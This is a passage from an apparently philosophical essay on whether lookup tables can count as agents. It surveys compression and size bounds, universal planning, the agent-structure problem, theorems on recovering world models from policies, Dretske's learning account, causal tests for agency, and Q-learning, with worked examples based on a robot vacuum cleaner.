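According to McDermott, David Dowe and Alan Hájek would require a program to be of reasonable size to pass the test, so that it achieves "compression" of information about the world. A complete table would fail. A program that talked perfectly well might also fail for being too large, so an examiner would have to measure the program as well as talk to it.

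Dennett had made a similar proposal to Block at a conference in 1978. It became the amended definition, which requires a system to produce its sensible responses in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block considers the definition a surrender to psychologism because of this requirement, but according to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Dennett favours it anyway. This is hard to reconcile with *True Believers*, where Dennett treats combinatorial explosion as a fact about how believers in our world must work and not as part of what makes them believers.

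Block also finds the word "averts" ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, his machine might do that in a reasonably short test. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, humans might fail, since our minds may only postpone it.

Shieber answers the first half of this dilemma by calculating that the machine can't postpone the explosion beyond half a minute. He also points out that the condition should concern storage, because the tree grows exponentially while the tree-searcher has little searching to do at each turn. Block had complained that the amendment was ad hoc, but Shieber thinks a ban on exponential storage only makes precise people's objection that the machine has memorised its replies. This makes the amendment less arbitrary, but it is still a condition on what happens inside the machine, so Block's point about psychologism stands.

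### Ruling out a table by the length of a program

Shieber uses the size of the universe as his limit on the size of the machine. If we know how long a program is, we can set a much tighter limit. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a blog post by Alfred Harwood, calculates how many correct answers it takes to show that a program of a given length isn't a plain table.

Suppose the program has given the right output for N different inputs. Harwood counts something as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and every output, so the table has 2N entries. It can save space by replacing the entries with codes and giving the commonest entries the shortest codes. If entry i occurs nᵢ times and its code is lᵢ bits long, the length of the table is

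L = Σ nᵢ lᵢ

The codes can't all be short, because the program has to be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. For this to be possible they must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. The shortest table uses up the whole of this allowance, and minimising L under that constraint gives lᵢ = log₂(2N / nᵢ). If no entry occurs more than once, every nᵢ is 1, and

L = 2N log₂(2N)

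Harwood's example is a 10,000-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. The formula gives 9,989 bits for N = 501 and 10,011 bits for N = 502. After 502 correct answers, the program can't be a plain table, because the table would be longer than the program. It might still be computing some other function that happens to agree with the expected one on those 502 inputs.

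The bound assumes that the table stores its inputs, but a table doesn't have to. Each of the vacuum cleaner's 1,364 rows pairs a different history with one of 3 actions, and Harwood's method gives these rows a minimum length of about 18,978 bits. An engineer could instead put the histories in a fixed order and store only the list of actions, which takes about 2,162 bits. The robot would calculate the current history's position in that order and look up the action stored there. This program could be far shorter than Harwood's minimum and still hold a separate answer for every history.

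A commenter on the post raises a similar problem about programs that first convert an input into a position in the table. Harwood agrees that ruling out a table anywhere in a program would mean going by the number of different outputs, which doesn't help much with a robot that has only three.

Many programs also mix calculation with lookup. To square the last digit of a number, a program could divide the number by ten, take the remainder, and look up its square in a table of ten rows. Harwood counts this as computing the function because the whole program gives the right answer for every possible input, including ones that nobody has listed.

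### Universal plans

Robotics researchers had a version of this argument in the 1980s that was about agents from the start. Marcel Schoppers proposed giving a robot a "universal plan", which specifies an action for every situation it could be in. He imagined a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocks them over. A robot with only one planned sequence of steps would get stuck, but one with an action for every arrangement could carry on from wherever the baby left the blocks.

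Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objects that the plan would be too big. Suppose a robot has n sensors, each of which is either on or off, and every combination of readings is possible. There are then 2^n situations. If the robot also has *a* actions that it can perform in any combination, the number of different plans is (2^a)^(2^n). Ginsberg compares this with the number of circuits that an engineer could build from g gates, each of which combines two signals into one. There are at most

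16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

of these, because each gate has one of 16 types, and each of the 2g + a connections can come from any gate or sensor. If g is too small, there aren't enough circuits to go round, and most plans will have none. With a single action, a typical plan needs about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40.

Schoppers can reply that robots don't need typical plans. Most of these plans are gibberish, and the useful ones may be among the few that fit into a small circuit, as the vacuum cleaner's does. Ginsberg accepts that this is possible in principle but says Schoppers hasn't shown it. His example is a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nils Nilsson found a compact plan for this, but only by putting much of the planning into special sensors, which reported how much of the word the robot had built and which block to move first.

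The example no longer looks so difficult, because a phone could easily store an action for each of the 4,596,553 ways to arrange nine blocks in towers. Twenty blocks, however, can be arranged in more than 3 × 10^20 ways. Ginsberg also thinks that the right action often depends on details that no small plan would include. If the baby keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the sensible choice may depend on whose baby it is.

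Ginsberg accepts some use of stored answers. He considers it practical to plan for all the reasonably likely situations, and he thinks approximate plans suit activities such as walking or playing a video game. Nilsson suggested that one of the stored actions could be to stop and plan. Ginsberg agrees that this would work, but the robot would then need a planner as well as a table. Schoppers had shown that arranging stored plans as a decision tree cut the time needed to find the right one by about 30 per cent. Ginsberg replies that most of the effort probably goes into deciding what to do when no stored plan exists.

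Ginsberg notices that his counting argument also applies to planning programs, since a computer running one is a collection of gates. Most policies have no small implementation, whether as a table or as a planner. His only reason for believing that machines can plan is that people evidently can, and he says that this depends on the world behaving predictably. A small mechanism can choose well in a vast number of situations only if those situations have something in common that it can use.

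### What compactness is evidence for

When a system handles far more situations than it could have stored, we can conclude that it uses what those situations have in common. Aaronson's account of the reply to Searle suggests how it might do this, and we can make a similar inference about agency. Suppose a robot must consider 20 independent yes-or-no facts and may have any of 10 goals. A table with a row for every combination needs 10 × 2^20 = 10,485,760 rows. A robot that records the facts and the goal separately needs only 24 bits for both, plus a procedure for working out an action from them.

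The second design has something that could play the role of a belief and combine with different desires, which the standard theory of action requires and Chalmers found missing from an ordinary table. Because this design saves so much space, a capable robot is more likely to be organised this way if its size is limited. Alex Altair proposes a limit on description length for a similar reason.

The argument from size doesn't show that being compact makes something an agent. The vacuum cleaner with 4 rows is much more compact than the one with 1,364, but both only look up their movements. A thermostat is more compact still. Block's particle-path computer also doesn't need an exponentially large store, and it has nothing that obviously counts as a belief or goal of its own. So a size limit excludes the complete table, but not all the other systems that people have wanted to exclude.

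Compactness may not be necessary for agency either. In Block's region of infinitely divisible matter, a table of any size could fit inside a robot, so the robot's success would no longer be good evidence that it wasn't reciting stored answers. But if it did weigh its goals against what it knew, it would be doing so as much as the same robot would here.

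## The view that agent-like behaviour needs an agent-like structure somewhere

A robot of limited size that copes with a vast range of situations probably weighs its goals against what it has recorded about the world. Some researchers hope to prove more generally that anything that behaves enough like an agent owes its behaviour to something with an agent-like structure. A lookup table could satisfy this rule without having that structure itself, as long as the structure exists elsewhere, for example in whoever filled in the table.

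### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant asked in a short 2019 post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, as Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* recounts. By agent-like architecture he means, roughly, a model of the world, a goal, and a search through possible outputs for one that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He admits that these terms have no exact definitions, and much of the problem is finding definitions that make the claim both true and useful. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the claim true but uninformative.

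Garrabrant argues that a giant table, which seems to refute the claim, isn't directly a counterexample, because the only way to get such a table may be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. Similarly, a program that prints every possible table would print the right one, but somebody would still have to pick it out. His longer version of the claim is therefore that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. He compares this to the idea that correlation does imply causation, in the sense that when two things vary together, there should be a cause somewhere, even if neither causes the other.

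Printing every possible table doesn't help. For the vacuum cleaner, a few lines of code could print all the ways of filling in the table's 1,364 rows, but specifying which one to use takes about 2,162 bits, as many as writing out the actions directly.

This doesn't yet show that the choice requires anything like an agent. Suppose a program tries each of the 81 possible four-row tables in the real room for a day and keeps the one that leaves the floor cleanest. The program searches, and it has a goal of sorts, but it has no model of the room because it uses the room itself. Natural selection is similar. The digger wasp *Sphex* responds to the same stimulus with the same routine every time, and one could say that the search for that routine took place over its ancestors' lives. Garrabrant wants a definition broad enough to include evolution, though he suspects that evolution alone may not get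 much further than the wasp. That breadth makes his claim easier to defend, but it also means finding agent-like architecture behind a table doesn't show that anyone deliberated.

### Yudkowsky's search for the source

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument about consciousness in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), where "GLUT" stands for "giant lookup table". He imagines a table controlling a human body that writes philosophy papers about consciousness. A table would be extraordinarily unlikely to contain such papers by chance, so Yudkowsky asks how they got there.

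If someone computed the table from a description of a human brain, a conscious process produced the papers, and the table is like a mobile phone transmitting a person's speech. If someone generated tables at random and picked one that talked like a human being, the consciousness was in whatever picked it. A philosopher might insist that the right table came up by pure chance. Yudkowsky answers that the philosopher has then specified the outcome, so the table's behaviour still originates with a conscious person, outside the thought experiment.

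The phone is much like Block's radio, and McDermott used his troupe of actors to make the same point about tables that people write. Yudkowsky adds that the source can be someone who only selected the table and never wrote any of its replies.

Yudkowsky denies that the table is conscious, but Garrabrant's claim leaves open whether the table is an agent. The claim is consistent with both Dennett's view that a predictable enough table has beliefs and desires and the view that the table has no agency of its own, which would follow if Block's verdict applied to agency too. To conclude that only the maker is an agent, we would also need to assume that a system can't be an agent unless the structure is inside it.

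### A table made by chance

Yudkowsky thinks a working table that formed by accident, and that nobody wrote or selected, wouldn't be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. Tracing the table's source can't support this view, since it has no source. His essay suggests a different reason through an imagined functionalist, who complains that the table has "the wrong pattern of levers" and can't form beliefs about beliefs. That complaint applies to every lookup table, however it came about.

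Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment helps to separate history from structure. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson held that it has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it has had no past contact with the things they refer to. Swampman has a working brain but no relevant history, whereas the accidental table has neither.

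| What agency requires | Swampman | Accidental table | What a defender must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right behaviour | Agent | Agent | Why it doesn't matter that the table only looks up entries |
| The right structure now | Agent | Not an agent | Which structure is needed, and why a table can't have it |
| The right history | Not an agent | Not an agent | How long Swampman must live before it starts to act |

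Garrabrant can accept any of these verdicts, but the accidental table is an exception to his claim unless the claim is about probability. A random process would fill in all 1,364 of the vacuum cleaner's rows correctly about once in 10^651 attempts, so he can say that we will practically never meet such a table. His clause about what brought the table to our attention also covers tables that philosophers specify. It works less well for a universe large enough to contain every possible table, because someone there could live near the working one and come across it without searching.

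She would have little reason to trust a table filled in by a random process. Even if its first three actions were right, its fourth would have only one chance in three of being right. If an engineer filled in the table, three good actions would be some evidence that the fourth will be good too. So a table's history matters for predicting its actions, even if it doesn't matter for deciding whether the table is an agent.

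### Wentworth looks inside the system

John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, wants to find the structure in the system itself. He starts from a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of states. He hopes to show that such a system very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as, for example, the system gets larger.

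He describes both parts by their inputs and outputs. The search process takes any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan, though it needn't try possible actions one by one. The world model takes observations and answers the search process's queries. Apart from random noise, no information may reach the search process by any other route. This gives "structure" a fairly definite meaning, and an ordinary lookup table has no such structure. A proof that a system behaves *as if* it had these parts doesn't count. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof, or for a disproof together with a proof of a weaker version.

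In the comments, Alex Flint suggested possible counterexamples. A virus can leave a whole population coughing without planning anything. A computer can take over many others by running an attack that its programmer set up the day before. One reader replied that very few arrangements of a computer's memory contain such an attack, so we should count the programmer as part of the system. Flint answered that very few arrangements of atoms form a programmer either. He added that the attack is much simpler than a person and so more likely to arise by chance.

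Flint's answer also causes trouble for Yudkowsky's method, because the trail of improbability doesn't naturally stop when it reaches an agent. But unlike the computer attack, a complete table for conversation would be so much bigger than a person that it is far less likely to arise by chance than a person is. If we found one, we would have good reason to look for a maker.

Flint also describes a planner that has no separate world model. It starts with a rough plan and samples several ways the world might be. It adjusts the plan a little to suit each one, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence, and then repeats. Flint expects it to arrive at the same plan as a system that stores an overall picture of the world. If he is right, even something that plans may lack the two parts Wentworth is looking for. Flint thinks it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient planners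 have to keep those parts separate.

### Altair's sketch of a theorem

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) sets out what a theorem supporting this view would have to prove. In its setup, a policy repeatedly receives an observation from its environment, updates its internal state, and takes an action that changes the environment. Roughly, a policy has agent structure in Altair's sense if it models its world, uses the model to predict the outcomes of possible actions, and picks the action whose outcome it values most.

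The environments have to be varied, because simple rules do well in narrow ones. A policy that always follows the left-hand wall will get through any maze without loops. The vacuum cleaner's 4-row table works well in a world of two squares.

With a varied class of environments, the argument would go as follows:

1. Run every policy in every environment for t steps and give it an overall score.
2. Discard every policy whose score falls short of the ideal by more than ε.
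3. Discard every policy whose description is longer than ℓ bits.
4. Measure the agent structure S of the policies that remain, on a scale where an ideal agent scores 1 and a lookup table scores 0.

The third step is meant to remove complete tables, which grow exponentially with time even if they store only actions. If the limit ℓ were too low, it would remove the agents as well, so Altair keeps it at or above the length of some policy that is an agent. Another way to remove tables is to add new environments until they produce observations for which the tables have no row.

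Altair would like to find a function f such that every remaining policy π satisfies

S(π) ≥ f(t, ε, ℓ)

Ideally, f would approach 1 as the policies run longer, the permitted shortfall shrinks and the length limit tightens. Someone could then use a machine-learning model's size, running time and performance to work out the minimum agent structure it must have.

Altair says this claim isn't even a conjecture yet, let alone a theorem, because most of the quantities in it are undefined. The inequality is trivially true if f is always 0, and Altair allows that a whole family of policies might perform perfectly without any agent structure. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index of posts last edited in March 2026, lists no proof or disproof. Even a proof wouldn't settle whether a table can be an agent, because Altair assumes that a table scores zero, which McDermott would dispute.

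### Testing what an adaptable agent must know

Some narrower theorems exist, such as the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this theorem proves much less than its reputation suggests. It is reputed to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but by its standard even a policy that does the same thing in every state can count as a model.

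Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a stronger result about agents that can adapt to change. The environment consists of variables, some of which cause others, and each variable has finitely many values. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. That decision doesn't affect any variable in the environment, so the result covers diagnosis and forecasting but not a robot that moves around. The best decision must depend on how the environment works. Someone then interferes with one or more of the variables, or chooses at random between several such interferences, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to decide well without practice under the new conditions.

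If the agent decides optimally after every change of this kind, its decisions reveal the whole causal network behind its score, including the probabilities. The theorem holds for almost all such environments, and the exceptions require finely tuned probabilities. If the agent's expected score can fall short of the best possible score by up to δ, its decisions reveal an approximate network, which may leave out weak causal links. For small δ, the errors in that network's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

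The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot predicts each evening whether square B will be dirty, and scores a point for each correct prediction. Normally B is dirty on 20 per cent of evenings, so the robot should predict "clean". A tester now announces that, with probability q, she will spill dirt there herself. The probability that B is dirty becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.2, which passes one half when q is 0.375. If the robot switches to "dirty" at that point, the tester can calculate the 20 per cent from q.

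She can also force a window open on the evenings when she doesn't spill dirt, then repeat the test with it forced shut. If the robot switches at different points in the two tests, the window affects how dirty the floor gets. Otherwise, any correlation between open windows and dirty floors must have another explanation.

### Recovering a world model from a robot's choices

The 2025 theorem covers agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current one and choose from at least two actions. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another must stay fixed. A world model is an approximation of these probabilities.

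The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals to achieve now, at the next step or eventually, and it can offer alternatives, any of which will do. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can estimate each probability P with an error of at most

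√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent can handle goals about a hundred times deeper, the limit falls to about 0.007.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's wheels sometimes slip, so that Right takes it from A to B only 70 per cent of the time. A tester asks it either to do Suck first and then reach B on *at most* r of its next ten attempts, or to do Left first and then reach B on *more than* r of them. Its first action commits it to one bet, so it should choose the more likely outcome.

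| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Suck |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Suck |

The robot switches at r = 7, so the tester can calculate that Right works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. More attempts would narrow the range. An imperfect robot might choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which would make the estimate less precise.

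The argument fails for an agent whose goals only concern the next step. That agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy reveals nothing definite about the probabilities. They also tested a version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

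Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to policies that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. Under the second extension, even an agent that can't tell any states apart can do as well as possible at these bets by choosing the right first action and then moving at random. It may win a bet without being able to tell that it has. Such an agent knows some odds, but it does very little that looks like navigation.

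*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related results for agents that do well on average over a family of prediction tasks. One is that an agent with partial information must not confuse situations that the tasks require it to tell apart. A complete table meets this requirement because it has a separate row for every history.

### Does a table contain a world model?

Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside, so their theorem applies to a table as well as to a planner. A table runs for a fixed time and some goals have no deadline, but a long enough table can meet the requirement if δ is above zero. The tester could calculate how often the wheels slip without running the table, by looking up the first action for each value of r from 0 to 10, which takes only 11 rows.

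By the theorem's definition, the table contains a world model. McDermott could welcome this as evidence that a program's knowledge remains when someone rewrites the program as a table. Others will conclude that the definition is too broad. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous". Richens and colleagues say they have shown that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

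An engineer could look for the difference by tampering with the machine. If a planner stores the figure 0.7 in one place and she changes it to 0.4, the planner will switch bets at r = 4 instead of r = 7, so its first action changes for three values of r. It will also revise any other plan that depends on getting to B. To change the table's behaviour in the same way, she would have to find and edit each affected row. The slipping wheels explain why the rows are consistent with one another, but no part of the table represents the wheels. If a world model has to be something the system itself can use to work out what would happen, the table doesn't have one.

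The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains information about its world. It doesn't quite show that the agent must have *learned* that information, although Richens and colleagues put it that way. A designer could have supplied it, and an accidental table that met the theorem's conditions would contain it even if nobody had ever measured the wheels. The theorem supports part of Garrabrant's claim, since success at enough goals does require information about the world, but it doesn't establish whether anything ever searched for a plan.

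### Goals that a table has never met

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* sets a more demanding threshold. An agent must build a world model, use it to compare the likely consequences of different actions, and be able to perform the best one reliably. The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus when the chance of rain is 80 per cent. Exercise is worth 5 to her and getting wet is worth −10, so walking scores −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. The expected value of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so she should take the bus if its expected value is higher.

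According to the paper, a system that picks the best action across many environments must already contain a prediction of what each action would lead to. But a table row that reads "80 per cent chance of rain: take the bus" contains no prediction about walking. Whoever wrote the row may have needed one, but that is again a fact about the table's history, not the table itself. The paper also cites a theorem by Richens and colleagues as a sign that a capable neural network must in effect be using a world model, which is more than Richens and colleagues say they have proved.

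The paper accepts that modelling and looking up differ only by degree in ordinary physics, because a system with a world model also relies on similarities to earlier cases. But it argues that the distinction becomes sharp in a purely quantum system. Comparing several actions requires a copy of the model for each one, and no quantum process can perfectly copy an unknown state. A purely quantum system therefore could not deliberate in the paper's sense, though it could carry out a fixed mapping from input to output exactly, because that needs no copies.

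The paper's objection that tables can only interpolate when a goal is new does apply to a complete table once a task runs past the table's time limit. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's table covers bets on ten attempts, and someone offers the robot a bet on whether it will reach B more than 66 times in 100. If it uses the nearest stored proportion, 7 in 10, it will bet against. This is wrong because a robot that succeeds 70 per cent of the time has about a 78 per cent chance of reaching B that often. A tester who had estimated the 70 per cent success rate from the table's 11 rows could work this out, but the table has no procedure for doing so.

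## The view that an agent must learn and choose by the effects of its actions

Suppose someone rewires the vacuum cleaner so that the command Right drives it left. The four-row table still lists Right for a clean square A, so the robot keeps pushing against the wall. A robot that learned from results would soon try something else. Several philosophers and computer scientists think this difference matters for agency. On their accounts, an agent behaves as it does because it has learned what its actions lead to, or it would behave differently if they led to something else. A table filled in by a designer usually fails these conditions, but the accounts disagree about systems that learned once and then stopped.

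### Dretske on how an inner state gets its job

You walk to the kitchen because you want a drink and believe there is one in the fridge. But nerve impulses move your legs, and a complete account of those impulses seems to leave nothing for your belief to explain. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to find a role for the belief by distinguishing two kinds of cause. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer's mouse is the "triggering" cause of the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are "structuring" causes.

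Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a garage door that opens whenever the day gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. This explains how the door opens, but not why someone connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace. The owner may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

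Dretske thinks that beliefs explain behaviour in this second way, and that learning does the wiring. For an output of type B to be an action, he requires that:

1. some type of internal state, R, is correlated with a feature E of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce B when it is in R;
3. it learns this partly because R is correlated with E.

Dretske's standard case is a rat in a cage with a light and a lever. Pressing the lever produces food only while the light is on. At first, the brain state that indicates the light has no effect on the rat's paw movements. The rat then happens to press the lever while the light is on, gets food, and gradually learns to press whenever the light goes on. The brain state now makes the rat press partly because it indicates the light, since the food depended on the light. Dretske says that the state has acquired the function of indicating the light,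 and he counts it as a simple belief.

The vacuum cleaner's sensor also enters a state that is correlated with dirt, and this state causes the robot to suck. But a designer connected that state to sucking because *she* knew what it indicated, so the table meets only the first condition. In the accidental table, the correlation played no part in creating the connection.

Learning matters partly because it seems to make behaviour the agent's own rather than its designers'. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent must own the mechanism that produces its actions, and that it comes to own it by learning. His example is a simple program that plays a defender. An attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and the program earns a reward when it blocks the attack by moving to the same place. Nobody tells it what the arrows mean. If the attacker always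 moved against its arrows, the same program would learn the opposite responses, so its designers haven't decided how it will respond to each arrow.

Räz also says that learning requires more than responding to one's history. A complete table responds to its history at every step, but its designer has already decided the response to each history.

But Dretske's conditions don't exclude every lookup table. A rat that had learned a separate response to each of four lights would have something very like a four-row table, and each response could still be an action. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that real beliefs aren't connected to behaviour so rigidly. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back, hit you or plan revenge, depending on what else I believe and want. Training that links one state to one movement can't explain this variety.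 On Chalmers's account, a table made from a person's mind has a similar problem, because it has no separate belief to combine with different desires.

### Would the system change if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. They think the method of Orseau and colleagues could misclassify such a rock as an agent because the method considers only what a system actually does.

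Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If someone now changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the same choice succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. A mouse that knows about the change should switch to the left.

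The test distinguishes ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes on one occasion, from "mechanisms", which determine how those variables behave in general. The mouse's rule for choosing is a mechanism, and so are the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. An investigator changes one mechanism at a time, leaves the change in place for many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it, and observes whether the mouse's rule changes. Two further experiments show what the mouse is after:

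- She makes the mouse's choice have no effect on where it goes. If its rule still responds to the place of the cheese, it isn't responding for the sake of what its choice achieves.
- She makes the mouse's chance of getting the cheese independent of its position. If it stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the investigator can make any change she needs in a way the agents can respond to.

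A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. They count the training as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

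The same reasoning applies to the vacuum cleaner. The four-row table doesn't respond to the crossed wires, but its author would have swapped Left and Right if she had known about them, so the author and the table together pass. A training process that tried out tables in the real room would pass too. The accidental table was not created by a process that would have adapted.

A *complete* table is harder to exclude. When the robot with crossed wires tries to leave a clean square A and fails, its history becomes "A clean, A clean". The row for this history contains Right, but a designer who suspected such a fault could have written Left and used the crossed commands in every row that follows. The robot would then seem to discover the fault and correct for it. If we treat each move as a new round, the robot changes its behaviour because its actions have different effects. A long enough table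 could pass a test of any fixed length.

A lookup table could pass Kenton and colleagues' test even though its entries never change, because the test is about behaviour. They count human beings as agents because people usually act differently once someone tells them that their actions have new consequences. A complete table for a talking robot would include rows for being told this, so the robot could act differently too. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, which bases its definition on theirs, explicitly allows this kind of adaptation and says that a language model adapts to the conversation so far even though its parameters stay the same. The test therefore excludes policies that don't respond to evidence about their own effects, but it doesn't exclude all stored answers.

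The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes, as Kenton and colleagues accept. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that one can draw the same causal model with or without separate variables for the mechanisms, and that the test finds an agent in only one of the drawings. To avoid this, it proposes a definition that uses only ordinary causal models.

### A table of values that changes

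Learning doesn't require getting rid of tables. *Q-learning*, a standard method of reinforcement learning, can store its knowledge in a table with one number for each combination of situation and action. The number, written Q(s, a), estimates how much reward will follow in total from taking action a in situation s. The vacuum cleaner has four possible percepts and three actions, so its table would have 12 numbers. At each step the system looks up the numbers for its situation, takes the action with the highest one, and then updates that number:

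new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count.

Suppose a robot chooses between Left and Right once per trial, and estimates the reward as 0.2 for Left and 0.7 for Right. Each trial ends after the choice, so there are no later rewards to include. The learning rate is 0.5, and Right has just stopped giving rewards.

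| Trial | Value of Left | Value of Right | Choice | Reward | New value of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Right | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | Right | 0 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.175 | Left | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The robot switches after two trials with poor results. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take twelve. A stored policy that always outputs "Right" would never switch.

The table this robot consults at every step contains criteria for comparing the options, not answers, so the robot is a learned chooser with a lookup table inside it. Its learning is quite limited. If Right started yielding rewards again on the fourth trial, the robot would never detect the change, because it always takes the action with the higher number and Left still yields 0.2. To avoid this problem, reinforcement learning systems often make some choices at random.

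McDermott's compiler could turn this learner into a complete table too, as long as the rewards were among the inputs. The row for one zero would contain "Right" and the row for two zeros would contain "Left", so the table would switch from "Right" to "Left" on the same trial as the learner. An observer could distinguish them only by looking inside, where the learner's numbers change and the table's entries don't, or by waiting until the table ran out of rows.

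### Butlin's two conditions

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it gave every category a probability, then received the correct label and used it to adjust its connections. It developed internal patterns that correlated with pandas, for example, and learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

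AlexNet's training is an example of *supervised learning*, in which the feedback specifies the right answer and the system's output has no effect on the next input. In reinforcement learning, the feedback only says how much reward an action earned, and the action affects what the system encounters next. According to Butlin, something is an agent if and only if:

1. a process that includes learning has led it to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs;
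2. that process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and that its function is to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction with the environment.

By this standard, the robot that chooses between Left and Right probably isn't an agent. Computer scientists call its task a bandit problem. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems generally aren't agents, because the situation is the same on every trial whatever they do. The robot learns which action brings the most reward, but it never has to act to reach a situation where it can get more.

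In a slightly longer task, the robot vacuum cleaner starts on a clean square A, and B is dirty. Moving right earns nothing, while sucking up the dirt in B earns 1 and ends the run. All the values start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first time the robot reaches and cleans B, the value of Suck there rises to 0.5, but the value of Right stays at zero. The next time it moves right, it arrives in B, where Suck is now worth 0.5, so the value of Right becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The robot now prefers moving right to doing nothing, even though moving right has never earned a reward, because it leads to a square where the robot can earn one.

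Butlin accepts several other ways of learning this. One of them, R-Max, uses two lookup tables, which record the situation to expect after each action and the reward to expect in each situation. The system then works out the consequences of every sequence of actions a fixed number of steps ahead and starts on the best one. Unlike a stored-answer system's table, which holds responses, these tables hold learned facts about the world.

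### When learning stops

Engineers often switch learning off once a system performs well enough. Suppose they do this with the vacuum cleaner, then save space by replacing its 12 numbers with the best action for each percept. The result is a four-row table, which may be identical to one a designer wrote by hand.

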